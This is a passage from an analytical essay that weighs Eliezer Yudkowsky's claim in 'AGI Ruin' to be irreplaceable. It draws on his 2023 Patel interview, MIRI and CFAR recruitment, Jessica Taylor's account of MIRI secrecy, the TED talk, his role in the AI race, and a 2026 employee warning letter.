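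A commenter on the challenge had the same difficulty with his own proposal, which was to make a theorem-proving AI bad at learning unrelated skills, such as predicting how people behave. Developers could test this by briefly training a copy on data about a dangerous skill, measuring how fast it improved, and discarding what it had learned. After posting the idea, he wondered whether it counted as Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky wrote in item 8 that nobody can build an AI able to drive red cars but not blue ones. He decided that he had added the general principle and the test.

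Even the defender who compared the list with Hubinger's earlier passages said, in the same discussion of *AGI Ruin*, that the list's claim that Yudkowsky worked everything out from an empty string didn't quite fit Yudkowsky's own account of how he changed his mind. He thanked Hubinger for his scholarship, and he thought Yudkowsky would prefer not to be the only person producing such documents.

Yudkowsky attached little value to the credit he claimed for corrigibility. He wrote that learning somebody else had published "low impact" first wouldn't make him more hopeful, because such ideas had always seemed to him easy to propose and much harder to turn into a solution in time. By that standard, having invented most of the principles is weak evidence that he could solve the problem, and a researcher who had invented none of them might still solve it.

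## The search for a replacement and the account given to the public

In item 41 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he "tried really really hard to replace myself" before his health got worse. If he searched for a long time and found nobody, that could be stronger evidence that people like him are rare than the fact that nobody else wrote a similar list, depending on where and how he looked.

### What he tried

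The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Yudkowsky about this in a 2023 interview, recorded the day after Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on AI training runs. Yudkowsky said he had written the Sequences, his series of essays on reasoning, "first and foremost" to create people who could take over from him. He had looked back at the dead ends that had slowed him down and decided there must be ten other people, some smarter than he was, who needed only a few hints to turn into "Super Eliezer". He called the essays "an instruction manual to the young Eliezers" who he thought must exist, but said "they are not really here".

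Patel asked what else he had done to train successors. "Just the sequences," Yudkowsky answered. He had once mentored somebody for a year, but he wasn't a good mentor and the person "didn't turn into me", so he chose methods that could reach more people. This is a short list for someone who tried so hard, but the essays were a huge amount of work, and he could fairly say that he didn't know of anyone else who had done as much to replace himself.

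Later in the interview, Patel asked whether finding a replacement had always been the main goal of the essays and fiction. This time Yudkowsky said that in 2008 he didn't know how little time there would be, and that he had two projects, raising the general level of reasoning in civilisation and building AI. The two answers can be reconciled, since a successor might well turn up among people who had learned to reason better. But in the second answer he no longer put the search for a replacement first, and he was recalling his motives from fifteen years earlier.

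Records from the time show more clearly that Yudkowsky and the institute were looking for helpers than that they were looking for a successor. His answer about the meteorite shows that he had thought about succession by December 2009, but he was describing what would happen after his death, not a search already under way.

That same month, Anna Salamon, who later ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning workshops, invited applications to the institute in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009). The institute offered room, board and, if necessary, airfare. Fellows would write academic papers, work on decision theory, improve the LessWrong wiki or make videos about AI risk. Salamon asked for capable people who cared about reducing threats to human survival, especially those unlike the typical LessWrong reader. She wrote that more than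 one brilliant person had not got in touch for fear of not being good enough, and that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it".

Some people who replied blamed a document from around 2002 about the programmers a Friendly AI would need. One reader's summary was that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Another said the document had discouraged him from thinking he could be useful to the institute at all. A commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, answered that the document was only for people who wanted to program the AI itself, and that it needed updating. He added that Salamon and her colleagues were "more effective cooperators than I am" and that he could work with "a much more restricted set" of people.

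That admission is important because he made it at the time and it doesn't flatter him. If he could work with few people, many able candidates would still have been unsuitable. A possible successor might also have read the document about programmers and never written to him. Nobody can count the people who stayed away, but the replies to Salamon show that there were some.

Yudkowsky's fiction is weaker evidence that he searched for a replacement. He told Patel that readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had picked up part of a way of thinking that people normally learn by being around others who have it. He hoped it had helped, but he didn't name the novel as one of his attempts to replace himself.

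The workshops and hiring were more clearly connected with research. CFAR spent most of its effort on other things between 2015 and 2018, but it ran some programmes meant to lead promising people to MIRI, including a summer fellowship of two to three weeks. MIRI also attempted an ambitious project with many researchers in 2020 and 2021. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee called the project the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing. The same employee, speaking personally, thought MIRI's team working on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and act, had done a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to the field. By that account, MIRI did find people who could do original work, even if none of them could do everything Yudkowsky did.

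### Why he thinks it failed

Patel asked whether somebody else would have discovered the field of alignment if Yudkowsky hadn't been around. Yudkowsky called this "a pleasant fantasy" and said he had seen no evidence for it. He pointed out that Apple had plenty of money and still hadn't found another Steve Jobs. He argued that people differ in so many ways that, even among eight billion, most have nobody very similar to them, so the world is full of problems that one person can solve and others can't solve "in quite the same way".

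Some invented numbers show how this could be true. Suppose a job requires ten independent traits, each of which one person in ten has. One person in ten billion would have all ten, so the expected number in a world of eight billion is 0.8. If the job requires only six of the traits, about 8,000 people qualify. The answer therefore depends on how many of Yudkowsky's traits his work requires. Most of the ways he differs from other people presumably don't affect whether he can find the flaw in a plan for aligning AI. Several people can also share a job that none of them could do alone. His argument makes it very likely that there is no second Yudkowsky, but it leaves open whether other people could do the work differently.

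Toward the end of the interview he gave another explanation, which fits the evidence better. Patel asked how a young person could prepare to work on alignment. Yudkowsky said that the key was telling good work from bad, and that nobody had ever found a systematic way to teach this. He pointed out that a quarter of Nobel laureates had been students of other laureates. He said that science depends on apprenticeship to pass on something that "we've never written down in a textbook".

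If Yudkowsky was right that people learn this skill by working next to someone who already has it, essays were a poor way to produce successors. He mentions only one year of the kind of mentoring he thinks works. His failure to find a replacement is then fairly good evidence that essays don't turn readers into people like him, but weak evidence that he had no potential successors. His health and his difficulty working with people may have left him no better option, and he did have close collaborators at MIRI, but these facts don't show how rare the talent is.

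He also considered whether his presence had discouraged others from trying to become Eliezer because they thought the position was taken. He replied that an existing Eliezer wouldn't have stopped him from trying. This describes his character well, but it doesn't show whether others were discouraged, because someone could have the ability without being as stubborn.

In the interview, Yudkowsky said that if he had died at birth, the world might be "pretty much like this one", with somebody else stepping up to fill the gap. He said he would bet against that, but that he would laugh and cry if he somehow lived to learn it was true. He also warned against trying to make the story of a planet into a story about oneself.

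### The successor the essays did find

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015 and is now its president, closely resembles the young reader Yudkowsky hoped for. In *On saving the world* (2014), Soares describes deciding at fourteen to save the world by redesigning its governments. He worked on this for about nine years, largely alone, and found that few people were able or willing to follow his ideas. He then started a website to teach a clearer way of thinking. While researching it, he kept finding articles from the Sequences that expressed what he was trying to say, only better.

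Soares recognised the patient explanations of someone trying to lead readers to a conclusion they would reject if they heard it straight away. When he understood the argument about self-improving AI, he felt as if he had "ten years worth of wind knocked out of" him. He knew he might be biased because he had learned about the danger from Yudkowsky, so he spent many months re-examining the question. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. In the same post, he wrote that MIRI had spent years encouraging this way of thinking and finding people who could work on the problem. This is the best early support for what Yudkowsky told Patel about the essays, though Soares described recruitment in general and didn't mention a replacement.

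So if the aim was to find an independent thinker and persuade him to take on part of the job, the manual worked at least once. But Soares writes that threats to human survival had "never even crossed my mind" before he read the essays. In item 39 of the list, Yudkowsky wants people who noticed the danger unprompted, so Soares doesn't qualify. Essays that explain the danger can't produce people who noticed it unprompted, so a reader could prove that ability only by finding problems the essays had missed.

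One alignment researcher commented that he thought he could have written something quite similar to the list early in 2022, before seeing a draft. But he was sure he wouldn't have derived it from scratch in a world without Yudkowsky, and he didn't know how much attention he would have paid to alignment there. He expected he would have studied much the same theory, possibly for use in biology or to make AI more capable. His comment supports Yudkowsky's claim to have drawn people to the problem, but weakens the claim that only one person could write the list.

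Soares's view of saving the world is hard to reconcile with the idea that any one person is irreplaceable. He wrote that if one person's chance of success is one in a million, "there had better be a million people trying". If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them would succeed, no matter which, would be about 63%.

### What it was like to share the work

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilization, had come up with several of the ideas in the Sequences before she joined MIRI. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she says she turned down a job at Google to work at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She valued the conversations there and did some of her best research.

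Taylor recalls several people at MIRI saying that there would have been no real chance of saving the world without Yudkowsky. This claim that he was irreplaceable came from his colleagues, and she reported it at least four years after hearing it. Her post is mostly critical of him, but in it she says she considered him a philosopher of world-historical importance, though less important than Kant, Turing or Einstein.

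She calls beliefs of this kind "rarity narratives" and doesn't condemn them. She thinks that people who do something very hard really are unusual, and that her own work is rare and important. But she argues that such beliefs can make a group insular, so it learns less from outsiders and relies too much on a few special people. They can also push members to attempt, or pretend to attempt, work beyond their abilities. At MIRI, she came to believe that it was "uniquely my job" to solve alignment, because she kept noticing how other people fell short. She suggests checking a great thinker's reputation by reading other philosophers, following the citations and seeing how much of the insight comes from each source.

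She also describes obstacles to independent work. She writes that MIRI's leaders became very secretive as they came to expect AGI sooner. They told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on and to go through an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. People there discouraged her from publishing a post on when human-level AI would arrive, saying that discussing it openly could bring it closer. Someone in the community told her that if she expected AGI to take longer, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She later added a note that Yudkowsky would strongly disagree with settling a question that way.

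In another incident, Salamon complained that Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, was causing a MIRI employee to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood her to mean that the community needed to agree on who its leaders were. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because Vassar was encouraging people to lower their opinions of others but not to raise them. Only people who were there could say whose memory is correct. In either account, someone who thought Yudkowsky was wrong might reasonably have expected trouble for saying so.

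The secrecy affects the argument in the list. Taylor dates the secrecy to about 2017. A commenter on her 2021 post argued that MIRI couldn't be an advocacy group because it had said almost nothing for four years. In 2022, Yudkowsky complained that nobody else had written up the dangers in about the previous five years. For most of that time, the people who knew his thinking best worked at an organisation that published very little. MIRI's leaders might have been glad to see a list of dangers, which isn't a secret algorithm. But an employee whose colleagues thought even a forecast was too dangerous to publish had a good reason not to try writing such a list.

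Soares thought Taylor was honestly reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. She had written that he often talked about the need for a plan in which a small group would use a limited AI to take control of the world. He said this was only his best concrete idea at the time and that he had no great confidence in it. He also said that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and that he had regularly urged all AGI research teams to make such plans. Taylor answered that she hadn't meant the group had to be MIRI, and linked to his correction from her post.

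If Soares remembers correctly what he meant, one of MIRI's leaders thought another organisation could do the decisive work. That fits the more modest reading of the small-team plan and shows how a new researcher could hear a claim to be indispensable that the speaker didn't intend. His correction doesn't address the secrecy or what other people told her about Yudkowsky.

A psychiatrist commenting on the post thought Taylor had left out the important context that she belonged to a circle around Vassar, who by then was very critical of MIRI. He conceded that he lacked hard evidence for some of his claims. If he was right, she may have interpreted events at MIRI more harshly than others would have, but the secrecy rules would still have existed.

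### "I more or less founded the field"

In a six-minute TED talk in 2023, Yudkowsky made the claim that people most often attribute to him. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said, "I more or less founded the field two decades ago," when nobody else considered the work rewarding enough. He had wanted to start early so that there would be less of a rush later, but he added, "I consider myself to have failed."

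Unlike his statements of 2000, this is a claim to have created the field of alignment, though "more or less" leaves room for others. His claim about everyone else is too strong if he meant that nobody else was working on the problem, since Hibbard and Bostrom both were, but it is easier to defend if he meant that nobody else had made it a full-time job.

Journalists have usually been more careful. TIME called him "one of the founders" of the field, and DT Next, an Indian newspaper, described him as among the first to warn of the risks from powerful AI. His critics also consider him a leading figure. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that the AI safety community has no central argument but does have "a central figure", Yudkowsky. They had been accused of doing work that would destroy the world, so they had no reason to flatter him. But treating him as central suited them, because one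 man's book is easier to answer than a field whose members disagree.

Yudkowsky wrote that book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Soares. Barnett and his co-authors thought it came closer than any other text to a standard case for AI doom. According to *Nate Soares*, a short biography from the publisher, Hachette Book Group, Soares has worked in the field for over a decade and has written a large body of technical and semi-technical work on alignment. His co-authorship is therefore hard to reconcile with any suggestion that Yudkowsky is the only person who can explain the danger.

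Joint authorship doesn't refute item 41, though. Soares learned about the danger from Yudkowsky, and writing a book for the general public is a different task from finding the flaws in technical proposals. By 2022, Yudkowsky had worked with Soares for years and knew his work well, yet he still wrote that humanity had only one gamepiece that could write the list. Either he thought Soares lacked something the list required, or he was exaggerating.

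Yudkowsky has praised other researchers in terms that are hard to reconcile with "only one". In a bleak assessment of the field, he said that Paul Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, and that with ten more of him "something might go right". In the same sentence, he said that Christiano's ideas were all wrong. Still, the remark suggests that the additional researchers humanity needs don't necessarily have to be like Yudkowsky.

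### Blame for the race

Yudkowsky's influence also helped the companies he wanted to stop. He introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel in 2010, and DT Next reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman also suggested that he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was not a disinterested source, since he had a company to promote and his compliment made its best-known critic one of its inspirations. But if he was telling the truth, Yudkowsky had a large effect on the history of AI, nearly the opposite of the one he wanted.

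When Patel raised this, Yudkowsky replied that if you tell people something is dangerous, some of them conclude that it must be powerful and rush to get it first. He accepted that his warnings may have left the world with less time. He said that if he could go back and try again, he might look for a message that would attract researchers without exciting the people who wanted to build AI. But he said he was "not that smart" and "not that wise," and he wasn't sure he could find one.

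He took responsibility for the effect but said it had still been right to speak, even if everyone would die sooner as a result, because the alternative was to let people "sleepwalk into death". In the TED talk, he expressed a separate sense of failure, that he had started early and the field still wasn't ready. He accepts that he may have contributed to the AI race, but puts most of the blame on the people who heard a warning and treated it as an opportunity.

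Without Yudkowsky, DeepMind might have found another investor, and other people might have started a company like OpenAI. Anyone who thinks the field of alignment would have appeared without him should consider whether the companies would have too. Yudkowsky has to be consistent as well, and if history depends on individuals as much as he told Patel it does, his contribution to the race may have been decisive.

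### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter of warning called "Pacing the Frontier". Whatever was true in 2001, by then it would have been plainly false to claim that nobody besides Yudkowsky was making the effort, if the effort meant warning people about AI.

Attributing that claim to him in such a simple form would be unfair. He told Patel in 2023 that humanity had left the problem to "me and a handful of other people", which allows for others, and he was describing the previous twenty years. A letter from 2026 can't show that anyone was working on the problem in 2003. It also doesn't show how many of its signatories were doing alignment research, since an engineer can ask for slower progress without knowing how to make an AI safe.

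The letter is even weaker evidence about whether other people could do what he does. In item 41 he had already distinguished agreeing with his list from being able to write it, and signing a letter is close to agreeing. It takes conviction, and sometimes courage if the signatory's employer might object, but it doesn't require finding a fatal flaw that others have missed. Someone would have to look at the signatories' research to learn how many of them can do that.

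The letter is more relevant to whether the warnings still depend on him. If he had retired that June, more than a thousand people in the industry would presumably still have signed it, and journalists would still have had something to report. This fits Carl Shulman's forecast that others would step in, though here too some of the signers had probably learned about the danger from Yudkowsky.

People were also still arguing with Yudkowsky by name in 2026, four years after he complained that nobody had replaced him. A new evaluation of his 2022 list appeared on LessWrong in April, and an August post there covered the researcher Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind and his disagreements with Yudkowsky.
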